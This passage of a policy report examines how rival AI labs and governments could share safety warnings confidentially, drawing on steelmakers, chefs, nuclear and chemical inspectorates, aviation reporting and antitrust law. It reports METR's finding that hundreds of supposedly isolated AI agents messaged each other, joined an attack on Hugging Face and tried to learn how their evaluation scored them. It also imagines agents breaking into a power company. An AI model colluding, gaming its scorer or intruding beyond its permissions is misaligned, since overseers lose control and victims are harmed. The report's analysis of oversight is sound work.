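A would find it harder than Microsoft did to expel a partner. Microsoft lost little by expelling DPTech, but A would lose B's warnings, and the two want each other's warnings equally.

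### Steelmakers and chefs

Rivals sometimes exchange secrets without a contract, because anyone who abuses the exchange gets no more help. Eric von Hippel described such an arrangement among American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces, in a 1987 article and at greater length in the book chapter *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988). He interviewed managers at the four largest producers, six others chosen at random and one that its peers had called unusual. The first ten all traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a rival's workers for free or sent staff to help set up its equipment.

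The managers expected something in return, though they kept no exact tally. "If they don't let us in we won't let them in," as one company, Chaparral, put it. Quanex, the exception, told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the others and did not trade. He could not independently check the managers' descriptions of their trading, but ten companies gave similar and detailed ones.

Von Hippel modeled when this works. R is what a piece of know-how earns a firm even when its rival has it too, and ΔR is the extra it earns while the rival does not. Two firms start with one piece each. If both share, each earns 2R, and if neither does, each earns R + ΔR. A firm that listens but gives nothing back earns 2R + ΔR and leaves the other with R. Trading can therefore pay only if R is larger than ΔR. Under the earlier repeated-game condition, if rivals notice every refusal, a firm keeps trading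 as long as its δ is at least ΔR/R. With a δ of 0.7, it will share know-how if keeping it exclusive would add no more than 70% to what it would earn anyway.

ΔR can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they traded most know-how freely, but stopped when their companies were about to compete for an important government contract and resumed once somebody had won it. AI laboratories might behave similarly in the weeks before a major release, when a warning from a rival could be especially useful.

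Traders also could not control where their know-how went next. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton because it knew how to roll a shape that no other minimill could make. It appears to have lost that advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department. Top managers had set only general guidelines and left each engineer to judge what to keep secret.

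AcaWiki's *Norms-based intellectual property systems* summarises a study of French chefs by Emmanuelle Fauchart and von Hippel, based on 10 interviews and 104 questionnaires. The chefs expected a colleague who received a recipe not to copy it exactly, to credit its creator and not to pass it on without permission. They were much more likely to refuse information to colleagues they thought broke these rules.

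Giada Di Stefano, Andrew King and Gianmario Verona tested similar rules in an experiment with Italian chefs. They consulted eight Michelin chefs in Milan to write realistic scenarios about sharing recipes and techniques, then presented the scenarios to the head chefs of 2,529 restaurants in the Michelin Guide. Tuck School of Business' *How Italian Chefs Share Knowledge* reports a response rate of 21.1%, with 492 complete surveys.

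*Kitchen confidential* (2013) found that chefs were less willing to share knowledge with competitors, but more willing to share it with well-regarded colleagues and with those whose behaviour was easy to see, such as chefs nearby. *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth* (Di Stefano, King and Verona, 2016) later found that chefs trusted neighbours more because they expected them to follow the rules. The 2013 study concluded that such norms matter but do not fully replace other ways of protecting knowledge. One reason may be that a cook can disguise a copy. A chef quoted in Bocconi University's *Revealing Secret Recipes* complained that a superficial change to a recipe is enough to escape any penalty.

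The same researchers then asked when chefs punish someone who breaks the rules. They interviewed 23 chefs and analysed 534 completed surveys. Chefs could refuse to share again, stop lending ingredients or staff, or complain to colleagues. Todesco, in *Crime and Punishment in Gourmet Cuisine Kitchens*, gives these results:

- Chefs were 17.2% less likely to punish a violator with a high reputation.
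- They were 18.4% more likely to punish one who worked nearby.
- Those more inclined than average to punish were 18.2% less likely to share in the first place.

The chefs worried that colleagues would see the punishment itself as bad behaviour. If AI companies share that worry, B's good reputation could protect it from punishment as well as encourage A to trust it. The chefs also reacted more strongly to the copying of a signature dish than of a technique, which diners usually can't see. The reward change is more like a technique, since B's customers would see only a model that was better at chemistry.

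The surveys recorded what chefs said they would do in invented situations, and about four in five of those approached did not respond. Chefs may act differently when a rival actually copies their dish. The experiments are more useful for showing what chefs consider before they trust someone than for predicting how often an AI company would punish a breach.

### When both sides are governments

No court, including the International Court of Justice, can decide a dispute between two governments unless both consent. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given it. A government that shares a secret therefore has to rely on what it can withhold, how else it can respond to a breach, and whether the other government will punish its own officials.

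Withholding information worked quickly after the May 2017 concert bombing in Manchester. British police had shared evidence with American agencies, and *The New York Times* published photographs of it two days after the attack. Greater Manchester Police stopped sharing information about the investigation with the Americans, but other intelligence sharing continued. The police resumed sharing about a day later, after the United States gave new assurances. The two countries were close allies with a great deal to lose, and the British response was narrow and easy to reverse.

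Withholding data in return does not always restore an exchange. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged data about their nuclear forces. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data, but Russia did not return to the exchange before the treaty expired in February 2026. Both governments still said they would keep notifying each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. They had a strong reason to, since either side might mistake an unannounced test for an attack.

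A government can also retaliate in an unrelated area, for example by restricting trade or expelling diplomats. This gives it more ways to respond, but it also exposes the secrecy agreement to quarrels over other issues. In August 2019, after Japan restricted exports to South Korea, Seoul announced that it would end the two countries' agreement on sharing military intelligence, although nobody had accused Japan of leaking anything. Seoul reversed the decision in November, hours before the agreement was due to expire.

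Any strict policy of retaliation also has to allow for mistakes. Suppose two governments each have a 5% chance, in every exchange, of wrongly concluding that the other has broken the pledge. The chance that they get through ten exchanges without a false alarm is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. If one false alarm ends the arrangement for good, it will probably end within ten exchanges even though both sides are honest. A pause of a few weeks, with a chance for the accused side to explain itself, would do less damage.

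Governments can punish their own officials for leaking another country's secrets, which foreign courts cannot do. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, spent more than four years selling Russia secrets, many of which had come from Canada's allies. A Canadian court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2013. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 specifically covers damaging disclosures of confidential information that officials have received from other states.

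These laws are useful when an official acts against the government's wishes. If a minister orders the breach, or an intelligence agency uses a foreign warning to plan an attack, prosecutors are unlikely to pursue anyone. The two governments may also disagree about what counts as a breach. If an American official used the new incident channel to warn Beijing about a flaw in a widely used AI model, and a Chinese official passed the details to a security ministry, Washington might consider that a breach while Beijing considered it part of the official's job. The same disagreement could arise if a Chinese warning reached an American intelligence agency. The agreement would need to name the agencies that may receive a warning and forbid them to use it for attacks, although neither government could easily check whether the other had complied. International inspectors have their own confidentiality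 rules for this kind of problem.

### The tools compared

| Tool | What it changes | Where it has worked | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Chance of being caught | Narrowing the search for Winner to six people | Spoken leaks, shared passwords, logs that the other side controls |
| Marked copies | Chance of being caught | Linking the 2012 attack code to Microsoft | Retold or mixed text |
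| Planted details | Chance of being caught | Rooney's invented stories | Shared accounts; false details that mislead safety staff |
| Contract claims and agreed damages | Cost of being caught | Ordinary commercial losses that a court can estimate | Leaks that are hard to trace; harm to people outside the contract |
| Trade-secret law | Cost of being caught, and sometimes the profit | Waymo's settlement with Uber; Motorola's award against Hytera | Independent discovery; defendants with nothing in the country |
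| Exclusion | Cost of being caught | Removing DPTech from MAPP | Partners one still needs; people who already feel shut out |
| Later or less detailed warnings | Amount to gain | No public proof yet; Microsoft adopted them in 2025 | Honest recipients get less protection |
| Reputation | Cost of being caught | Steel minimills; chefs who can watch each other | Hidden misuse, prestigious violators, the weeks before a big contest |
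| Withholding between states | Cost of being caught | Manchester, 2017 | New START, 2023 to 2026 |
| Retaliation in other areas | Cost of being caught | Little clear evidence for secrecy pledges | Unrelated quarrels and false alarms |
| Punishing one's own officials | Cost of being caught | Delisle's conviction in Canada | Breaches that the government ordered |

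## Sharing through a third party that keeps the secret

A cannot punish B without evidence of a breach, and doing so hurts A while A still needs B's warnings. A might avoid the problem by telling B nothing and taking its finding to a trusted third party, which receives secrets from rivals and acts on them without passing them on. The third party could test B's next model for the dangerous capability without telling B how A's model acquired it. Governments have relied on similar bodies for decades, mostly to detect treaty violations.

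### Why a witness stays silent

In 1978 the United States found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Publishing them would have helped other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but Washington kept them to itself. In the 1990s it also withheld evidence from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which it had helped to set up and pay for. The evidence linked senior leaders to atrocities, and the chief prosecutor complained that he would be unable to indict them.

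A government gains by proving that a rival has broken the rules, but the proof may reveal how the government found out. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. People will change phones if a transcript of their call is published, and an informant whose words are repeated may go to prison or die. In 1962 the Kennedy administration published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and won a great deal of support. In a memo the next year, the CIA complained that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

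Companies create the same difficulty for their governments in trade disputes. South Korea once refused to give the European Union details of its shipbuilders' costs, saying competitors would exploit them. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding a subsidy.

A government could publish its conclusion and leave out the source, but Carnegie and Carson argue that a court or an inspector can do little with a bare conclusion, and that other governments will doubt it because the accuser has a stake in the outcome. The government could also show the full evidence only to its closest allies, which protects the source but may not persuade enough people. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, for example, and still need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

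An international body can help a government use secret evidence without publishing it, provided the body can keep secrets and has a reputation for fairness. It receives the evidence, checks it against what it already knows, and publishes a conclusion without the sensitive details. Suppose a government would gain 4 by proving a violation but lose 10 by exposing its source, so it will not publish. If it briefs the body privately, it may gain only 3, because the body's verdict convinces fewer people than the evidence would. But it now loses 10 only if the body leaks, so it gains by sharing as long as the chance of a leak is below 30%.

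The body's secrecy therefore does not have to be perfect. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members used the systems anyway, because everyone else was shut out. Carnegie and Carson also found that sensitive information rarely leaks from the organisations they studied, and they attribute this partly to narrow mandates and short lists of recipients. Some of their evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, who have an interest in describing their systems as secure.

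### The record at the nuclear inspectorate

The IAEA spent its first decades mainly checking nuclear material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme, partly at a site the agency had been visiting. The agency's board then affirmed that inspectors could use information from member states. In February 1993 the United States showed the board satellite photographs of a North Korean site where the government appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The board demanded an inspection, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

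Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, collected new data on the intelligence that states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They repeated both findings in a book chapter, *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020).

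The first finding is easier to accept than the second. Carnegie and Carson compare the periods before and after the agency's reforms, and they acknowledge that the end of the Cold War helped make those reforms possible. It may also have made governments more willing to share, and it changed how many of them wanted nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its weapons in those years for reasons that had little to do with the reforms. The number of suspected facilities may also have fallen because some governments had learned to hide them better.

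The agency's reputation depends partly on its willingness to reject bad evidence from a powerful member. In February 2003 the United States gave it documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. One letter, dated 2000, carried the signature of a minister who had left office in 1989. Early in March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, correctly told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic, but the United States still invaded Iraq two weeks later.

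### What the informants get in return

A body that relies on governments to volunteer secrets learns only what they choose to share. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to report their rivals and protect their friends, and describe this as a subtle form of influence over the body.

Suppose ten countries are breaking a treaty. Five are rivals of a government with good spies, and five are its friends. Inspectors find 20% of violations by themselves. The government discovers 60% of the rest but reports only its rivals' violations. The inspectors will learn of 68% of the rivals' violations and 20% of the friends'. About three quarters of the cases on their list will concern rivals, although both groups cheat equally often and every report is true. So inspectors who keep every secret and judge each case fairly can still give a misleading account of who is cheating.

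An informant also chooses when to share its evidence. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and the United States waited until April 2008 to brief the agency on its evidence that the building had been a nuclear reactor. By then Syria had cleared the site. ElBaradei publicly criticised the bombing and the delay.

The agency could depend less on informants if it had its own spies, but Carnegie and Carson doubt that governments would allow this, because they would be paying for an intelligence service that might one day investigate them.

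Secret evidence is hard on the accused, too. While investigating Iran, the agency held documents about alleged weapons research that the governments supplying them would not let it hand over. Iran could call them forgeries, and outsiders had no way to judge. In 2012 the Associated Press published a leaked document on the Iranian programme. Officials from a country critical of Iran had provided it to strengthen the case for stopping the programme, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute. Some people in Vienna suspected that the leakers wanted to prevent a negotiated settlement. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, refused to say whether it knew the document, since even a denial would have revealed something about its files.

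Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that inspectors and spies need each other. Spies are better at finding the first hint of a secret site, while inspectors can visit it and have the legitimacy to report what they saw. He concludes that sharing information is critical to verifying arms control agreements but puts the spies' sources and the inspectors' reputation at risk.

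The United Nations inspectors who worked in Iraq in the 1990s lost their reputation for independence. They relied on national intelligence services for staff and equipment, and Iraq accused them for years of spying. In January 1999 American officials told reporters that US spies had worked among the inspectors. The Security Council replaced the inspectorate at the end of that year. Its successor accepted intelligence from governments but tried not to give them any in return.

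### Confidentiality at the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has to inspect ordinary factories, because some ingredients of nerve agents also go into products such as pesticides and ink. The chemical industry worried that inspections would expose its production methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has a separate annex on confidentiality.

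The organisation grades sensitive information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, according to how much harm a leak would do. Information counts as confidential if the state it concerns says so, or if the director-general thinks releasing it could do damage. Staff may see only what their work requires, and each signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after they leave. Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to the Convention. A government that receives another's declarations must protect them and, if asked, explain how.

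The Convention also lets a state demand a surprise inspection of another, called a challenge inspection. The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets through managed access, which allows it to:

- remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
- let inspectors pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
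- in exceptional cases, admit only certain inspectors to certain areas.

If the state uses these measures to keep inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to show them in another way that it is complying. No state had demanded a challenge inspection by 2024, so the only evidence of how well managed access would work when a government had something to hide comes from practice exercises.

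Inspectors use a version of the second measure in routine work. They can run their instruments in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. A pesticide maker can then prove that a tank contains no nerve agent without disclosing what it does contain. This works because the Convention's drafters could list the chemicals that matter. A biology test for an AI model covers only the questions its designers thought of, so a model that passes may still help with a method the test doesn't cover.

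If a state believes the organisation has broken confidentiality, it can take the dispute to a commission of 20 people, four from each of the world's five regional groups. The director-general investigates breaches and can discipline staff or, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But under the Convention, the organisation is not liable for its employees' breaches, so a company whose recipe leaked could not expect the organisation to pay for the loss.

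The commission has apparently never had a dispute to settle. That may be because inspectors are discreet, but it may also be because a firm rarely learns why a competitor's process improved, just as A might never learn why B's team tried the second reward design first. Outsiders have wanted the files. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car parked beside the organisation's headquarters in The Hague.

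### How much an inspector may see

Rules like these let a state hide what is irrelevant to the treaty, but they are less useful when the evidence of compliance is itself the secret. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem is the main reason governments waste money on arms races they could have avoided by negotiating. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see must not help an enemy win a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

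Suppose the chance of catching a cheat equals the share of military sites that inspectors may enter. One government will disarm only if it has at least a 60% chance of catching the other cheating. The second government thinks opening more than 40% of its sites would invite an attack. They cannot make a deal, even if both would prefer disarmament to an arms race and neither intends to cheat. A deal would be possible if inspectors could learn more from each site, or if the second government believed that what the inspectors saw would never reach its enemy.

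Coe and Vaynman found evidence of the trade-off in three cases, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries: the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after 1991. Iraq destroyed most of its forbidden weapons early on but still obstructed inspectors for years. Inspectors who could go anywhere might learn how Saddam Hussein's bodyguards and security services worked, and Saddam had good reason to think the United States would use that knowledge against him. American and British air strikes on Iraq in December 1998 targeted those security services, among other sites.

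A government that plans to cheat will also complain that inspections threaten its security, so the complaint alone is weak evidence of a real security concern. The Iraqi case is persuasive because the regime had few weapons left to hide and endured years of sanctions for its secrecy.

AI developers would also face this trade-off. To prove that it was not using A's reward change, B would have to show A its training code, which would also reveal B's own best ideas. A third party could instead read the code and report only whether it contained the change. This would help if B trusted the third party more than it trusted A.

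### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Physicists have tried to reduce what an inspector needs to know. If two governments agree to dismantle warheads, each will want proof that the other is dismantling real ones, but any measurement detailed enough to identify a warhead would normally reveal how to build it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else.

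Their inspector compares the warhead with a template, which is another warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The numbers below are invented to show how it works:

1. The two sides agree on a target for every detector, say 1,000 counts. The detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so they contain no electronics for anyone to tamper with.
2. The owner of the warheads knows that a genuine one lets about 300 neutrons through to a particular detector. Out of the inspector's sight, the owner loads that detector with 700 bubbles, does the same sum for all the others, and prepares a second, identical set.
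3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the warhead on test.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object into the detectors.
5. The inspector reads the totals. If both warheads are genuine, every detector shows about 1,000, which the inspector knew beforehand.

If the warhead being tested is a fake that lets 380 neutrons through instead of 300, its detector shows 1,080. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32 either way, so one reading of 1,080 is suspicious, and a pattern of them across many detectors is conclusive. The owner could try to hide the fake by loading one set of detectors with 620 bubbles. But if the inspector puts that set behind the template, the readings will be 920 for the template and 1,080 for the fake. The owner escapes detection half the time, so the chance of escaping ten rounds with new detectors is below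 one in a thousand.

The random variation in the totals could also reveal the secret. A count of 300 varies by about 17, so if the owner loaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, the spread of the totals would reveal the 300. The owner therefore varies the loaded number at random too, so that the total fluctuates as any count of 1,000 would.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the method in computer simulations of a harmless object made partly of tungsten. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, built a working version and used it to tell apart patterns of small metal cubes. In a treaty inspection, the method would show only that a warhead matches the template, so a fake template would make matching fakes look real. The inspector could reduce this risk by picking the template at random from missiles on duty. Fast neutrons also pass through different forms of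 uranium or plutonium in much the same way, so the inspector would need a further measurement to rule out a copy made of the wrong material. The method also cannot find warheads that their owner has hidden from inspectors.

An honest owner can also give away a secret by mistake. If the loading is slightly wrong, the readings will differ from 1,000 in a pattern that depends on the design, so the owner has good reason to be careful and to worry.

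Cryptographers can do something similar for AI models. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, describes a way to prove that a particular hidden model produced a particular output. Generating the proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took less than 15 minutes, but that is still far longer than the model needs to produce the output. B could use such a proof to show that a sealed model had refused every question on a biology test, but not to show that B had no other model.

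### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI developers have so far relied on people to act as the third party. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier companies embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. METR already works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, so it may become the first organization to hold current secrets from both.

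A trusted third party must both keep secrets and act on them. Suppose that a METR employee at A learns about the reward change, and that a colleague at B sees B's researchers planning the same thing. If they may not compare notes, neither can recognise the danger, even though they have the necessary information between them. If they may, they still have to warn B without breaking A's confidence.

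An anonymous warning would protect A poorly. If only three developers, including B, could have made the discovery, B can easily narrow the source to the other two, and A's job advertisements may reveal which one it was. The IAEA's informants have a little more cover because the agency has roughly 180 member states, but less when the evidence comes from spy satellites, which few of them have. METR could protect A better by adding a biology test to the set it runs on every developer's models. If the set has 49 other tests and every developer receives the new one on the same day, B learns nothing about A until B's own model fails, and then learns only that somebody thought the question was worth asking.

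This would require A's permission, which a contract could give in advance. The published terms cover what METR may tell the public, and Anthropic's confidentiality rules could well forbid METR from designing a test around a secret it learned there. A clause allowing evaluators to turn confidential findings into general tests would be very little burden on A.

The evaluators have the same weakness as the nuclear inspectors, since they see only what the companies let them see. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry about losing access next year. Making the terms of access public helps, because outsiders can then notice if a company tightens them after a bad report. It also helps that several companies have made the same promise, since an evaluator that loses access to one can still work with the others.

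The reviews of the attack on Hugging Face by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, show how much an outsider can publish when a company cooperates. Besides confirming the attack, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR also judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them and were less focused on stealing the answers.

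METR could hardly have reached that judgment without reading much of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to keep that material private. Other developers could use the finding immediately, without OpenAI's model or training methods, by checking whether their own agents were studying their scorers.

This was an easier test of outside review than A's finding would be. The public already knew about the attack, so silence would not have protected OpenAI's reputation. Hugging Face also had records, which made it risky for OpenAI to give reviewers a misleading selection. If an evaluator finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, there may be no victim whose logs reviewers could compare with the developer's.

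### Clearinghouses and standards bodies

A clearinghouse collects reports from many organisations and passes on what the others need to know. American aviation got one after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

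The Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports the following year. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report, and return the part of the form that identifies the sender to that person. NASA has since received well over a million reports.

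A developer deciding what to send to the US clearinghouse of July 2026 would want to know whether it works more like NASA's office or like the FAA's first attempt. That depends on who can read a report, whether any of those readers can punish the sender, and whether warnings go out without revealing their source. Hiding the source is harder in AI than in aviation, because only a handful of companies could report a new capability at the frontier, while thousands of pilots fly into Dulles. An AI developer's report could also help its competitors, which a pilot's confession does not.

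The Frontier Model Forum already passes warnings between its members, but it is accountable to them. The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body, and indexed the report under the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, presumably the body's intended name. Such a body could write standards without learning anyone's secrets, but to check whether developers meet them, it would need access much like METR's and confidentiality rules much like the chemical inspectors'.

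Launching the body without government oversight, as planned, might encourage candour for the same reason that pilots preferred reporting to NASA, but it would also leave the body with little power over a founder that stopped cooperating. NASA's scheme did not have this problem because the FAA could still punish a pilot it caught by other means.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started with something much simpler, a direct line. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a separate dialogue on AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) described the Chinese statement as a single page that was light on details. The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"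 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said the leaders had agreed to prefer that term (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described two plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. One was a channel through which either country could quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models, and the other was talks on how to test advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that there had been no public statement on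 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

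Bessent reported a more definite promise about military AI, but he described it in two ways. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would cover even a drone's choice of route, but the second might exclude most military decisions in a war. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the promise appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans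 in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

| Announced | Who has described it | Still unclear in public by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments, in writing | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, what follows an alert |
| Dialogue on AI (September) | Both governments, in writing, under different names | What the two sides will tell each other about testing |
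| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump, to reporters | What they are and when the two sides will negotiate them |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent, in an interview | Which decisions it covers and how either side could check |

The dialogue's next session was due on 27 November. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first, and officials prepared for the second through the two countries' trade-talk channels, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. These officials know each other and have direct access to their leaders, which should help in a crisis. But a warning about AI could easily get caught up in a dispute over tariffs or chips. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent also said after the summit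 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who read that might hesitate to tell Bessent about a fault in a Chinese model.

The most obvious use for the channel is to prevent an accident from looking like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Suppose that agents from an American laboratory break into a Chinese power company, and that Beijing initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%. If Beijing finds the intrusion and asks about it, Washington will say it was an accident. Washington would say this whether or not it was true, so the answer should leave Beijing's estimate at 20%.

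A warning that arrives before Beijing has noticed anything is more informative. If a government would send one after 60% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, the estimated chance that the attack was deliberate falls to about 2%. The channel can therefore help even when messages can't be verified, if the sender discovers the accident quickly and can reach the right person. But OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the victim had announced it.

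If the warning comes too late, Washington would have to show Beijing evidence that the attack was an accident, such as the agents' logs and instructions. Those would reveal how an advanced American model works and perhaps which other systems it can enter. An inspectorate that both governments trusted could read the logs and report only whether anyone had ordered the attack. The published plans include no such body, and the channel runs directly between the two governments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Until the two governments appoint an inspectorate, each will have to decide how much secret information to show the other to prove that an attack was accidental.

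## When the law forbids secrecy or forbids sharing

The law limits what A and B can pledge. Competition law may forbid them to share certain information with each other, and incident-reporting laws may require them to report certain information to the authorities. Whistleblower law may protect an employee who reveals what both companies promised to keep secret.

### What competitors may tell each other

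The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal whatever good they might do. They judge most other cooperation by a "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the choice between these tests would decide a case about an agreement to slow AI development.

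Sharing information can also break the law if it helps competitors coordinate. A's lawyers would therefore stop its researchers from telling B about A's planned prices, its computing costs, the size of its next training run or the release date of its next model. They would worry much less about sharing a jailbreak, evidence of a break-in or a test for a dangerous capability.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, drew a similar line for computer security in April 2014. In a joint policy statement, they said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical material, such as the signatures that identify malicious code and the defences against it. This excluded prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans, as a legal guide carried by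 Mondaq explains. The next year Congress passed an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information.

In A's warning to B, the test result is clearly about a threat, but the reward change is closer to product design. Including a release date is riskier still, and A can usually leave it out, though B may want it to judge how urgent the danger is.

B's promise not to exploit the reward change should be easy to defend, since B would have had nothing to exploit if A had kept quiet. But if the promise also stopped B from using the method after finding it independently, two competitors would have agreed to keep a useful technique off the market. The usual exception for independent work therefore helps both companies.

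A safety motive does not make an agreement legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a pact on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the companies settled without admitting it. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. These cases help explain why officials distrust competitors who agree to hold something back for the public's good.

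### The argument over a waiver

In September 2026, Amodei called on frontier developers to slow down and wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His proposal went beyond warnings to include joint limits on the computing power that companies use for training and on the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight's summary.

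Members of Congress had already drafted an exemption. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered a version in June as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed a similar amendment to the annual defence bill, and the amendment appears in the Congressional Record of 13 July.

Both texts would let companies exchange information in good faith about listed AI security risks. The list includes help with biological and other weapons, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft by China and certain other countries. Companies could also exchange information to coordinate a delay in developing or releasing AI, if they first told the attorney general in writing what the risk was and what they planned to restrict. Latta's version would also require them to tell the FTC. A company relying on the exemption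 would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose.

The exemption would protect a recipient only if it used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. If B used A's reward change to raise its chemistry scores, it would lose its protection and might face an antitrust claim as well as A's claim for breach of contract. But losing the exemption would deter B only if the exchange would be illegal without it, and A's warning would probably be legal anyway.

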